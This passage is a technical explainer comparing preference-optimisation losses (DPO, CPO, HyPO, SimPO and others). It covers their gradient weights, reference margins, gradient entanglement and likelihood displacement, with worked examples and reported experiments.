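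Two programs can be similar in wording but very different in quality. Cai and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for the largest number in a list, where the correct answer is max(xs) and a near miss is max(0, max(xs)). The two programs return the same result unless every number in the list is negative. A label based on passing every unit test gives them opposite ratings, while a score based on the share of tests passed might rate them almost equally.

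A pair can also be close in wording and likelihood when one response is plainly wrong. An example is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" paired with the same sentence ending in "Sydney". The tokens before the city name contribute equally to both log-likelihoods, so they cancel out of the policy margin. If the policy gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.05, the margin is log 18, or 2.9 nats. With β = 0.1, the contrastive weight is 0.43, close to its value at an exact tie. For the weight to fall to 0.1, Canberra would have to be about 3.5 billion times as likely as Sydney. At this β, the contrastive weight is moderate for almost any pair that differs only in the final word, whether the difference is trivial or makes one response wrong.

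A pair can look nearly tied in quality even when one answer is wrong. In the dataset of Wu, Cai and colleagues, every rejected solution ends in a wrong answer, so no pair is tied in correctness. They used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to rate how easily a reader could tell the rejected solution from the chosen one. It rated the difference as clear in 3,018 pairs, moderately clear in 1,057 and hard to see in 59, so only 1.4% of the pairs were nearly tied in apparent quality.

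### Comparing the weights

For the same pair, the two gradient weights are

contrastive: σ(−βΔθ)

DPO: σ(−β(Δθ − Δref))

The table below shows three pairs with starting margins of −30, 0 and +30 nats, with β = 0.1. The reference model is the starting checkpoint, so each pair's reference margin equals its starting margin.

| Starting margin | Contrastive weight at the start | DPO weight at the start | Contrastive weight after the margin rises by 10 | DPO weight after the margin rises by 10 |
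|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| +30 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The contrastive term gives its largest weights to pairs that the policy orders wrongly by a wide margin, about 20 times the weight it gives to pairs that the policy orders correctly by a wide margin. Pairs that are tied under the policy get an intermediate weight. DPO gives all three kinds of pair this same intermediate weight at the start of training, so removing the reference model changes only the weights of the pairs that aren't tied.

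The losses also differ in how far a pair's margin must rise before its weight becomes small. Under DPO, each pair's weight falls to 0.1 once its margin has risen by 22 nats. Under the contrastive term, the margin of the pair that starts at −30 must rise by 52 nats to reach the same weight, while the pair that starts at +30 already has a weight below 0.1.

For the two equally good summaries, this difference in weight comes entirely from length. The contrastive weight is 0.95 if the label favours the longer summary and 0.05 if it favours the shorter one, so a dataset with both kinds of label would mostly train the model to make long summaries more likely.

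A weight w can also be written as odds, w/(1 − w). For any given policy margin, the contrastive odds equal the DPO odds multiplied by e^(−βΔref). This factor is fixed for each pair throughout training. It is about 20 for a reference margin of −30 and 1.1 for a reference margin of −1. The slope of the sigmoid function never exceeds 1/4, which gives a limit on the difference between the weights themselves:

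|contrastive weight − DPO weight| ≤ β|Δref|/4

With β = 0.1, the weights differ by at most 0.1 on any pair whose reference margin is within 4 nats of zero. This range is a practical definition of "nearly tied under the reference model". At β = 0.01, the threshold would be 40 nats.

### When the reference margin is zero

When Δref = 0, the DPO loss reduces to CPO's contrastive term, so the two have the same value, weight and gradient throughout training. For such a pair, CPO and DPO differ only in CPO's NLL term.

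At a policy margin of zero with β = 0.1, DPO pulls on both the chosen and rejected responses with a strength of 0.05. CPO pulls on the rejected response with the same strength, but its NLL term raises the pull on the chosen response to 1.05.

The two losses weight a pair differently when it is tied under the policy but not under the reference model. If the policy margin reaches zero partway through training, the contrastive weight is 0.5, while the DPO weight is 0.05 if the reference margin is −30 and 0.95 if it is +30.

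The identity also applies to each pair separately, but all the pairs in a dataset train the same parameters. A DPO run and a run with the contrastive term would match exactly only if the reference margin were zero on every pair. If only a few pairs are tied under the reference model, the others make the two policies diverge, and the tied pairs then have different policy margins in the two runs.

### Similar wording and the size of the gradient

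How hard a pair pulls depends on its gradient weight and on the gradient of the policy margin, ∇Δθ, which shrinks to zero as the responses become identical. If the two responses are identical, the policy and reference margins are both zero, so the weight is 0.5 under both losses throughout training. Their likelihood gradients cancel, so the pair has no effect on the model under DPO. Under CPO, the NLL term still trains the model on the response, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

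Wu, Cai and colleagues found pairs with identical responses in Light-R1, a public preference dataset for reasoning. After they removed repeated questions and pairs whose two final answers matched, 1,659 of the 3,000 examples remained.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO makes strong updates when the relative margin is low, which raises the gradient weight, and when both responses have low probability. Similar pairs may meet either condition. The second condition holds for the derivative with respect to the probabilities, since the derivative of log π is 1/π. It is less useful for predicting how a language model changes, because training adjusts parameters that feed into logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. If two responses differ only in their final token, the gradient of the policy margin with respect to the logits is +1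 for the chosen token, −1 for the rejected token and 0 for every other token, whether both tokens are likely or both are rare.

Low probability can still matter when the responses diverge earlier, because the later tokens then follow different text and their gradients no longer cancel in this way. A one-word difference near the start of a response can therefore produce a larger gradient than the same difference at the end.

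### In what sense the gradient is stable

A policy tie gives a stable gradient in a limited sense. The contrastive weight always lies between 0 and 1, changes smoothly, and is one half at the tie, so the gradient neither explodes nor vanishes. With β = 0.1, the weight stays between 0.40 and 0.60 while the policy margin is within 4 nats of zero.

Stability can also mean that a small change in the margin barely alters the weight, and in that sense a tie is the least stable point. The weight's sensitivity depends on the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly its slope changes. With z = βΔθ, the curvature of −log σ(z) is σ(z)σ(−z), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at z = 0.

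The size of that change depends on β. The loss curves most at a tie, but even there each nat of policy margin changes the weight by at most β/4, which is 0.025 at β = 0.1. The proportional change is smaller at a tie than on a pair that the policy orders correctly by a wide margin. At this β, one more nat reduces the weight by about 5% at a tie and by about 10% at a policy margin of +50.

Wu, Cai and colleagues treat high curvature as a sign that a pair's gradient is unreliable. They define a pair's usefulness as its squared gradient divided by its curvature:

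(1 − p)² / (p(1 − p) + ε)

Here p is the sigmoid of the current margin and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They favour pairs that the model confidently gets wrong, where p is near zero, the gradient is large and the curvature is small.

DPO measures its margin relative to a reference model, so p = 1/2 means that the policy has not yet moved from the reference model on that pair, whether or not the two responses are equally likely. When training starts from the reference model, p is 1/2 on every pair, so DPO starts at its point of highest curvature on all of them. The contrastive term starts at that point only on pairs that are tied under the policy. If high curvature did make pairs unreliable, the problem would affect every pair in DPO's first step.

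The formula also penalises ties less than the description suggests. Without ε, it simplifies to (1 − p)/p, which falls steadily as the margin grows. A tied pair scores 1, a pair with p = 0.9 scores 0.11, and a pair with p = 0.1 scores 9. Adding ε changes the scores but not their order. Ranking pairs by the size of their gradient, 1 − p, would give the same order, so dividing by the curvature does not push ties below pairs that the model already gets right. SAGE, the selection method that Wu, Cai and colleagues build on the formula, adds separate scores for the two responses and divides the sum by their combined length. The curvature term can change the order in SAGE, and removing it lowered performance by 2.9 points on each of two maths benchmarks.

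They also looked for a direct link between curvature and sudden jumps in the gradient. They measured the curvature of the loss in the direction of each pair's own gradient, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They counted a training step as a spike if the size of its gradient was more than twice the running median. Pairs in the top quarter for curvature coincided with spikes in 21% of the steps that included them, compared with 5% for pairs that SAGE kept.

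The experiment links spikes to curvature in the model's parameters, which differs from curvature in the margin. Parameter curvature depends on both p(1 − p) and the squared size of ∇Δθ, so a pair with an unusually large ∇Δθ could have high curvature and cause a spike without being close to a tie. Each step also used a batch of 16 pairs, so the effect of any one pair would be combined with that of the other 15. The result is a reason to watch for pairs with high parameter curvature, but it doesn't show that likelihood ties cause spikes.

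### Premature satisfaction

The losses differ most when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. Yuan and colleagues call these pairs pessimistic, and they are the ones on which DPO shows premature satisfaction. In their example (β = 1, Δref = −3, Δθ = −1), the contrastive weight is 0.73, about six times DPO's 0.12. With β = 0.1, the weights are 0.52 and 0.45.

A pessimistic pair has to pass through a policy tie before the policy orders it correctly. At the tie, the contrastive weight is always 0.5, while the DPO weight is σ(βΔref), which shrinks as the reference margin Δref becomes more negative. With β = 0.1, the DPO weight is 0.43 for a reference margin of −3 and 0.05 for a margin of −30.

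Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, proved an equivalent result about the loss. The policy orders a pair correctly if and only if the DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(−βΔref). With β = 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.55 for a reference margin of −3, but to 0.05 for a reference margin of −30. For a reference margin of +30, the loss could rise to 3.05 and the order would still be correct. We can therefore tell little about the order of the likelihoods from the DPO loss without knowing the reference margin.

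To test how often DPO corrects a wrongly ordered pair, one study used it to train Pythia 2.8B, an open model, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference dataset. When held-out loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ordered wrongly. Most of DPO's progress came from widening the margin on pairs already in the right order.

Premature satisfaction could explain this low rate, but so could the distance some pairs have to move. A pair that starts at −30 has to move 30 nats, and training may reach its best held-out loss before the policy has moved that far, even if the weights are still large. Telling the two explanations apart would require the distribution of weights at that point. Chen and colleagues also found that the pairs hardest to correct had much longer responses than the easy ones, as one would expect if length produces the large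 negative margins.

Length does not explain all of the wrong orderings. Chen and colleagues tested four public preference-trained models on pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset. By total likelihood, the models ordered only 40–42% of the pairs correctly. Averaging the log-likelihood over tokens raised this to 53–54%, which is still close to chance. On UltraFeedback, Meng and colleagues found that a DPO-trained model gave the rejected response the higher average log-likelihood in almost half of the pairs that DPO's implicit reward ordered correctly.

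"Premature" is the right word only if the policy should give the chosen response the higher likelihood. That is a reasonable goal when the two answers are of similar length, but it is less clearly right when a good answer is long and a poor one is short. Chen and colleagues found that early in training, the share of correctly ordered pairs and the quality of the model's own responses rose together. Once the policy had moved far from the reference model, the share kept rising while quality fell. Their explanation is that pushing the margins too hard can damage the general writing ability a model acquires in its initial training.

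### Clipping the reference margin

Yuan and colleagues propose keeping the reference margin when it is positive and replacing it with zero when it is negative. Their loss, called Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, is

L = −log σ(β(Δθ − max(0, Δref)))

HyPO is identical to DPO on pairs with a positive reference margin and to the contrastive term on pairs with a negative one. At a reference margin of zero, all three losses are equal. HyPO's initial weights are 0.95, 0.50 and 0.50 for the three pairs with starting margins of −30, 0 and +30, respectively.

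DPO subtracts the reference margin, which makes its weight smaller than the contrastive weight when that margin is negative and larger when it is positive. HyPO removes the reductions but keeps the increases. Since the sigmoid function is increasing, HyPO's weight is always the larger of the other two, so for any given policy margin it pulls towards the label at least as hard as either loss. This makes it hard to accept Yuan and colleagues' description of HyPO as preserving DPO's stability.

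HyPO puts more pairs in the right order than DPO does. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback with each loss, using the same starting checkpoint and settings. The policy gave the chosen response the higher likelihood on 55.9% of held-out pairs after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO. Adding an NLL term with a weight of 0.03 to DPO raised its figure only to 56.3%.

This comparison used β = 0.01, at which DPO's weights fall slowly. For a pair with a reference margin of −47, DPO's weight is 0.50 at the start and still 0.38 when the policy reaches a tie. HyPO's weights at the same points are 0.62 and 0.50, so it pulls about a quarter harder than DPO on such pairs from the first step onwards. HyPO's advantage in the experiment therefore probably comes more from this steady extra weight than from restoring weight to pairs on which DPO's had almost vanished.

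Yuan and colleagues made two further changes in the version they used for their main benchmark results, where it beat DPO. Its reference model had already been trained with SimPO, so the policy started from a different model and not all pairs began with a relative margin of zero. It also subtracts a constant of 10 nats from the margin, much as SimPO subtracts γ. At β = 0.1, this raises the weight of a pair tied under both models from 0.50 to 0.73.

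The reference model that still gave negative margins on about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs had also undergone SimPO training. SimPO compares per-token averages, but the measurement used totals, so this difference may account for part of the 45%.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) keeps the DPO weight unchanged and adds a penalty on a third response, which the reference model generates by choosing its most probable token at every step. The penalty is active only while the policy margin is negative, so it switches off when the pair reaches a policy tie. Its strength depends on the policy margin. Unless that strength falls to zero at the tie, a tiny change in likelihood near the tie can turn a substantial penalty on or off, whereas the contrastive weight has no such jump.

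### When the reference model is right and the label is wrong

A negative reference margin can also mean that the label is wrong. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may then amplify the error, because it pulls hard towards the response to which the reference model correctly assigned a lower probability. The contrastive term has the same weakness. For a mislabelled pair with a reference margin of −30 and β = 0.1, the weight in both losses falls from 0.95 at the start to 0.50 when the policy reaches a tie, while DPO's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.05.

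DPO's protection is crude because it reduces the weight in the same way when the label is right and the chosen response is merely long. It can also fail on mislabelled pairs, which *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* suggests tend to have low relative margins. Correctly labelled examples could cause this by teaching the policy to avoid a response that a wrong label marks as chosen. The relative margin on that pair would then become negative, and DPO's weight would rise above one half.

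That paper proposes estimating label uncertainty separately and reducing the gradient on pairs with uncertain labels. Such an estimate could distinguish an uncertain label from a long response, which neither the policy margin nor the reference margin can do.

### Responses sampled from the model itself

The source of the responses strongly affects the reference margin. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the original UltraFeedback responses with new ones sampled from the model to be trained. With the new responses, the reference margins varied less and averaged closer to zero. Shao and colleagues concluded that the reference model can be dropped when the training data comes from the model itself.

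The losses agree only when the individual margins are small, so an average near zero does not establish that they agree. For example, if two 300-token responses come from the same model and the log-probability of each token varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the margin between the responses would average zero before labelling, but its standard deviation would be √600, or about 24 nats. With β = 0.1, a pair one standard deviation from zero would have a contrastive weight of 0.08 or 0.92, compared with 0.50 for DPO at the start of training. This is only a rough guide because real tokens do not vary independently, but it shows that long responses from one model need not be nearly tied in likelihood.

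Shao and colleagues' loss reduces this spread. It multiplies the log-probability of the token at position t by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1, so later tokens count for less. With γ = 0.98, the standard deviation in the same example would be about 7 nats, and the contrastive weights one standard deviation from zero would be 0.33 and 0.67. CPO sums the log-probabilities of all tokens without discounting, so the case for dropping the reference model is weaker for CPO than for their loss.

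The case is weaker still when only one of the responses comes from the model. Cai and colleagues paired correct programs by GPT-4o with failed programs from several sources, and measured the log-likelihood of the failed programs under the reference model for a 7-billion-parameter student. Failed programs sampled from the reference model averaged −0.09 per token over 244 tokens, and those from a 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged −0.37 over 467 tokens, so typical log-likelihoods for whole programs were about −22 and −173.

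If the correct program had a log-likelihood of −40, the reference margin would be −18 with the first kind of failed program and +134 with the second. DPO would start with a weight of 0.50 on both pairs. The contrastive term with β = 0.1 would start with a weight of 0.86 on the first pair and about 0.000002 on the second, so the second pair would influence training almost entirely through the NLL term.

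## When the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls

A small step on either pairwise loss widens the margin, but does not guarantee that the chosen response becomes more likely or the rejected one less likely. The gradient weight controls only how strongly a pair affects the policy update. Whether each likelihood rises or falls depends on how the two log-likelihood gradients relate to each other, and we can infer little about this relation from a tie in likelihood.

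### Conditions for a single step

Write gw and gl for the gradients of log πθ(yw | x) and log πθ(yl | x). A gradient descent step on either loss, with learning rate η, moves the parameters by C(gw − gl), where C = ηβw is positive. For a small step, a log-likelihood changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with that movement. (The inner product ⟨a, b⟩ multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results, and ‖a‖² = ⟨a, a⟩ is a vector's squared length.) This gives

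change in log πθ(yw | x) ≈ C(‖gw‖² − ⟨gw, gl⟩)

change in log πθ(yl | x) ≈ C(⟨gw, gl⟩ − ‖gl‖²)

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the margin changes by C‖gw − gl‖², which is never negative. The separate changes have the right signs only under these conditions:

- The chosen response rises if ⟨gw, gl⟩ ≤ ‖gw‖².
- The rejected response falls if ⟨gw, gl⟩ ≤ ‖gl‖².

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng et al., 2024) derives both conditions and calls the underlying effect gradient entanglement, because the change in each response's probability depends on the other's gradient. At least one condition always holds, since the inner product of the two gradients never exceeds the product of their lengths. A small step therefore raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, lowers both, or raises both.

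Dividing by the gradients' lengths expresses the conditions in terms of the cosine of the angle between them. The chosen response rises if the cosine is at most ‖gw‖/‖gl‖, and the rejected response falls if it is at most ‖gl‖/‖gw‖. Gradients of equal length always satisfy both conditions, but one condition can fail when the gradients point in similar directions and differ in length. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the longer gradient, and both responses tend to fall when it does.

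These conditions do not involve the reference model. It affects C through the weight, so for a given policy and a single pair, DPO and the contrastive term step in exactly the same direction. Removing the reference model can change how the pairs in a batch combine, but it neither causes nor fixes the problem on any single pair.

When the two gradients in a pair are nearly identical, both responses are especially likely to move in the same direction. If gl = gw + d, with d small, the chosen response changes by −C⟨gw, d⟩ and the rejected response by −C⟨gw, d⟩ − C‖d‖². The shared movement is proportional to the length of d, while the separation is proportional to its square. If d points the same way as gw and is a tenth as long, the chosen response falls by 0.10 and the rejected response by 0.11, in units of C‖gw‖². The two move in opposite directions only if d is almost at right angles to gw.

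### One differing token

The claim about near-tied pairs is exactly right in the simple case where each response is a single token and training can adjust the logits freely. Let pw and pl be the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected tokens. The vector gw − gl has +1 at the chosen token, −1 at the rejected token and 0 elsewhere, so the chosen log-likelihood changes by C(1 − pw + pl) and the rejected one by −C(1 + pw − pl).

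At an exact tie, these changes are +C and −C. No other token's probability changes, to first order, so everything the rejected token loses goes to the chosen one. Away from a tie the movement is lopsided. With probabilities of 0.9 for "Canberra" and 0.05 for "Sydney", the chosen token rises by 0.15C and the rejected token falls by 1.85C. (The main text of Yuan, Zeng and colleagues prints the two probabilities in the wrong order in this formula. Their appendix has them right.)

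The same result holds in a slightly more realistic model. The network turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding, and its last layer takes the inner product of h with each token's unembedding vector to produce the logits. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues let training change only the unembeddings and assumed that the policy spreads its probability evenly over M tokens, including both responses. The inner product of the gradients is then −‖h‖²/M, which is negative, so both conditions hold whatever the lengths are, and the chosen token rises by as much as the rejected one falls.

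### Shared tokens before and after the difference

Longer responses usually share tokens, and these can overturn the result. When a pair differs only in its last token, the shared tokens before it contribute the same gradient, A, to both responses. In the model with trainable unembeddings, the chosen response then changes by C(s + ‖h‖²) and the rejected response by C(s − ‖h‖²), where s is the inner product of A with gw − gl and h is the hidden embedding at the last position. The shared tokens therefore shift both responses by Cs. If |s| exceeds ‖h‖², both responses rise or both fall, and a long shared opening makes this more likely. Even then, the last token of the chosen response becomes more probable and that of the rejected response less probable.

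Shared tokens after the difference can do more systematic damage. A token such as "sentiment" may follow both "Positive" and "Negative", but with different probabilities. Let p be its probability after the chosen word and q its probability after the rejected word. To analyse this case, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues in effect apply one change of logits to both contexts, as a network with shared parameters roughly would. If there is only one alternative to the shared token, their formula reduces to

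change in the chosen response at this token = −2C(1 − p)(p − q)

change in the rejected response at this token = −2C(1 − q)(p − q)

When p is greater than q, both fall. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, each shared token lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 0.24C, so five of them outweigh the gain of C at a differing token that starts from a tie. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, each shared token lowers it by only 0.02C, so more than 50 are needed to outweigh the same gain. The total decrease depends on how many later words there are and how strongly the earlier word affects them.

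The direction depends on the assumption that p is greater than q, which Yuan, Zeng and colleagues took from earlier work on DPO. The assumption is plausible after supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, or when the rejected response contains a mistake that makes its continuation surprising. If q is greater, the signs reverse and both responses rise at the shared tokens.

### A sentiment test with GPT-2

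Yuan, Zeng and colleagues tested these predictions by training GPT-2 small with DPO to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response gave the true label and the rejected response the opposite one. They varied only the words around the label:

| Format | Chosen response for a positive tweet | Chosen log-likelihood during training |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive. | Rose |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment. | Fell |
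| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Fell further |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Did not rise |

The gradients followed the same pattern. In the single-token format, the cosine between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses soon became negative and stayed there. It was positive with a suffix, and larger with the longer suffix. In one example of the prefix-and-suffix format, the gradients of "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while those of some identical tokens were almost parallel.

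The experiment supports the account of shared suffixes better than it supports the conditions. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues found that the two suffix formats did not violate the condition for the chosen response to rise, yet it fell. They suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. Another possible cause is interactions between pairs, which a calculation for a single pair leaves out. The chosen response for every positive tweet is word for word the rejected response for every negative one, so a step on one kind of pair directly opposes a step on the other.

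### What the NLL term changes

CPO adds a second pull on the chosen response. With weight λ on the NLL term, a step moves the parameters along (βw + λ)gw − βw · gl. Only the ratio of the two coefficients affects the direction:

r = (βw + λ)/(βw) = 1 + λ/(βw)

With the NLL term, the chosen response rises if ⟨gw, gl⟩ ≤ r‖gw‖², which is easier to satisfy than the condition without it. The rejected response falls if r⟨gw, gl⟩ ≤ ‖gl‖², which is harder to satisfy whenever the inner product is positive. The NLL term therefore helps keep the chosen response from falling, but it can also make the rejected one rise.

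At a policy tie with β = 0.1 and λ = 1, r is 21 if the NLL term is summed over tokens, as in Xu and colleagues' formula. Averaging the term over tokens instead effectively divides λ by the response length, so r is 1.4 for 50 tokens and 1.07 for 300. Hugging Face's documentation for TRL, a widely used training library, describes the logged term as a mean over the chosen responses, which is compatible with either convention. The size of the logged value distinguishes them, since for 50-token responses with a log-probability of −1 per token, an average would be near 1 and a sum near 50.

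A small example shows how much the ratio matters. Let gw = (1, 0) and gl = (1.2, 0.3), so that ⟨gw, gl⟩ = 1.2, ‖gw‖² = 1 and ‖gl‖² = 1.53. The changes below leave out a common positive factor:

| Ratio r | Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no NLL term) | −0.20 | −0.33 | +0.13 |
| 1.25 | +0.05 | −0.03 | +0.08 |
| 1.4 | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| 21 | +19.80 | +23.67 | −3.87 |

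The chosen response rises and the rejected one falls only when the ratio is between 1.2 and 1.275. Above 1.65, the margin shrinks because the NLL term raises the rejected response faster than the chosen one. CPO therefore does not guarantee that a small step widens the margin, which is the one guarantee that both pairwise losses provide.

When the inner product ⟨gw, gl⟩ is positive, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls if the ratio r lies between ⟨gw, gl⟩/‖gw‖² and ‖gl‖²/⟨gw, gl⟩. The upper limit is 1/cos² times the lower one, where cos is the cosine between the gradients. The limits differ by a factor of four at a cosine of 0.5, but by only 2% at 0.99. No single λ can keep r within such narrow ranges for a whole dataset of pairs with nearly parallel gradients. The ratio also drifts during training because w falls as the policy margin grows. When w reaches 0.1, r is 101 with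 a summed NLL term and 3 with one averaged over 50 tokens.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its own length before subtracting, which sets r to ‖gl‖/‖gw‖. To first order, this choice always makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range, and equals 1.24 in the example. However, training then needs a separate gradient for each response in a pair, whereas an ordinary loss needs only their combination.

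### Measured curves for DPO, CPO and SimPO

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues also compared the losses on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for one epoch and tracked the log-likelihoods on held-out pairs.

Under DPO, both responses fell, and the rejected one fell further. Under CPO with λ = 1, the chosen response rose consistently, as expected from the larger ratio. Under SimPO, both average log-likelihoods per token fell. Under every loss, the chosen and rejected curves tended to rise and fall together from step to step, whatever their overall trend. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues report that under SPPO the chosen response rose and the rejected one fell, as desired. SPPO is a loss that gives each response its own target instead of using a margin.

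Both DPO, which uses a reference model, and SimPO, which does not, lowered the probability of the chosen response. The curves are therefore consistent with the algebra, in which the reference model does not determine whether that probability rises or falls. CPO's result differs because of its NLL term.

SimPO divides each response's log-likelihood by its length, so for total log-likelihoods its ratio r is the rejected response's length divided by the chosen response's. This favours raising the chosen response when it is the shorter one. When the two responses are equally long, r is 1 and the conditions are the same as DPO's. Pairs that differ by one word usually have equal lengths, so length normalisation does not help the chosen response rise.

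### Likelihood displacement

Training can lower the loss while also lowering the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

DPO can make chosen responses much less likely even as their margin over rejected ones grows. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a deliberately long run that trained GPT-2 Medium with DPO on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs. From the end of the first epoch to the end of the last, the average log-likelihood fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for chosen responses and from −258.9 to −436.9 for rejected ones. The margin grew from 11.7 to 128.6, while the chosen responses became e^61 times less likely.

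Displacement can be harmless. A long response has a tiny probability to begin with, and if a paraphrase gains the probability that the chosen wording loses, the model's behaviour may hardly change. Razin and colleagues call such cases benign, and call displacement catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

They found both kinds in a setting where the earlier analysis predicts neither. They trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt was a question about whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token. The chosen token's probability dropped by at least 0.21 in every run. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and variants of "Yes" gained. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell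 from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were other spellings of "yes".

A single-token chosen response can become less likely because training changes the hidden embedding as well as the unembeddings. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' unembeddings, which raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points that way. Suppose the unembeddings lie on one axis, with "Yes" at −2, "No" at +1 and "Never" at +2. Preferring "No" to "Never" pushes the hidden embedding in the negative direction and changes the three logits by +2, −1 and −2. If the tokens' probabilities are 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, their log-likelihoods change, to first order, by +2.75, −0.25 and −1.25. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", but both lose probability to "Yes". In a real model, training the unembeddings tends to make the chosen token more likely,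 and either effect can be larger.

The example is relevant to near-ties in quality because two acceptable answers often differ along the same direction that separates them from an unacceptable one. Razin and colleagues reproduced the problem in safety training. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and used a reward model to rank pairs of the same type. Both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. DPO cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

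### CHES and edit distance

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let Hw be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and Hl the same sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES = ⟨Hw, Hl⟩ − ‖Hw‖²

This score has the same form as the condition for the chosen response to rise, with summed hidden embeddings in place of gradients, because in the last layer the inner product of two tokens' gradients is the inner product of their hidden embeddings times a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found these coefficients mostly positive in practice and set them all to one, so computing the score requires one pass of the model over the data and no gradients.

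They checked the score by sorting UltraFeedback by it, taking 512 pairs around each of five percentiles, from the lowest score to the highest, and training a model with DPO on each subset. In every model they tested, the probability of the chosen responses fell more as the subset's score increased, and it rose on the lowest-scoring subsets. They also sorted by edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. Edit distance did not predict where displacement would occur, since the probability of the chosen responses rose on almost every subset.

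This result seems to contradict Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), who in *Smaug* attributed the fall of chosen responses under DPO to small edit distances. Their explanation fits maths datasets, where many solutions differ by a single number followed by shared text. The suffix analysis predicts a fall in that case. The pairs in UltraFeedback are mostly separate answers to one prompt, and even the most similar of them may not have this structure. Edit distance also counts a changed word at the end the same as one in the middle, although only the one in the middle is followed by shared text. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with one-token answers, which share no tokens, so a small edit distance cannot be necessary for it.

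CHES has its own confounder, length. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms and raises the score. High-scoring pairs often had a short chosen response and a long rejected one, so part of the score's success may reflect length rather than similarity. *ChainPrune* (2026), which studies how to shorten models' written reasoning, attributes a loss of reasoning performance under both DPO and SimPO to gradient entanglement when the chosen response is the shorter one.

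For their safety data, Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version of CHES and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs increased refusals. Training on all the pairs with an added NLL term also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less. The filter mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers, so keeping only pairs with one of each might have worked about as well.

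### Remedies that change the balance between the responses

Many remedies in effect raise r, the strength of the pull on the chosen response relative to the push on the rejected one. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which subtracts a penalty inside the DPO loss whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. If the penalty is βκ times the shortfall, with κ constant, then r is 1 while the chosen response is above its reference likelihood and 1 + κ while it is below. Unlike the pull from CPO's NLL term, this extra pull stops once the chosen response is back at its reference likelihood, but detecting that requires the reference model.

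Other methods weaken the push on the rejected response. *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for doing so: the gradient that lowers a token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the push gets stronger as the token becomes less probable. Pairwise losses rely on the gradient weight to stop this, but at β = 0.1 the weight barely falls on near-identical maths solutions, just as in the Canberra example. Their loss drops the pairwise comparison. Its push on each token is strongest when the token's probability equals the reference model's, and the push on a rejected token fades to zero as the token's probability does.

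Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, keep the comparison and multiply the rejected response's term by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate depends on the rejected response's typical token probability, as ORPO defines it. At their default settings it is almost fully open at 0.37, is 0.5 at 0.10 and falls to about 0.08 at 0.05, which makes r roughly 1, 2 and 13. They trained Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF and measured the changes in log-likelihood on held-out data, including responses unrelated to the pair:

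| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | +14.45 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.41 | +14.81 | −25.07 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | +8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | +7.77 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −7.31 | +8.48 | −1.42 |

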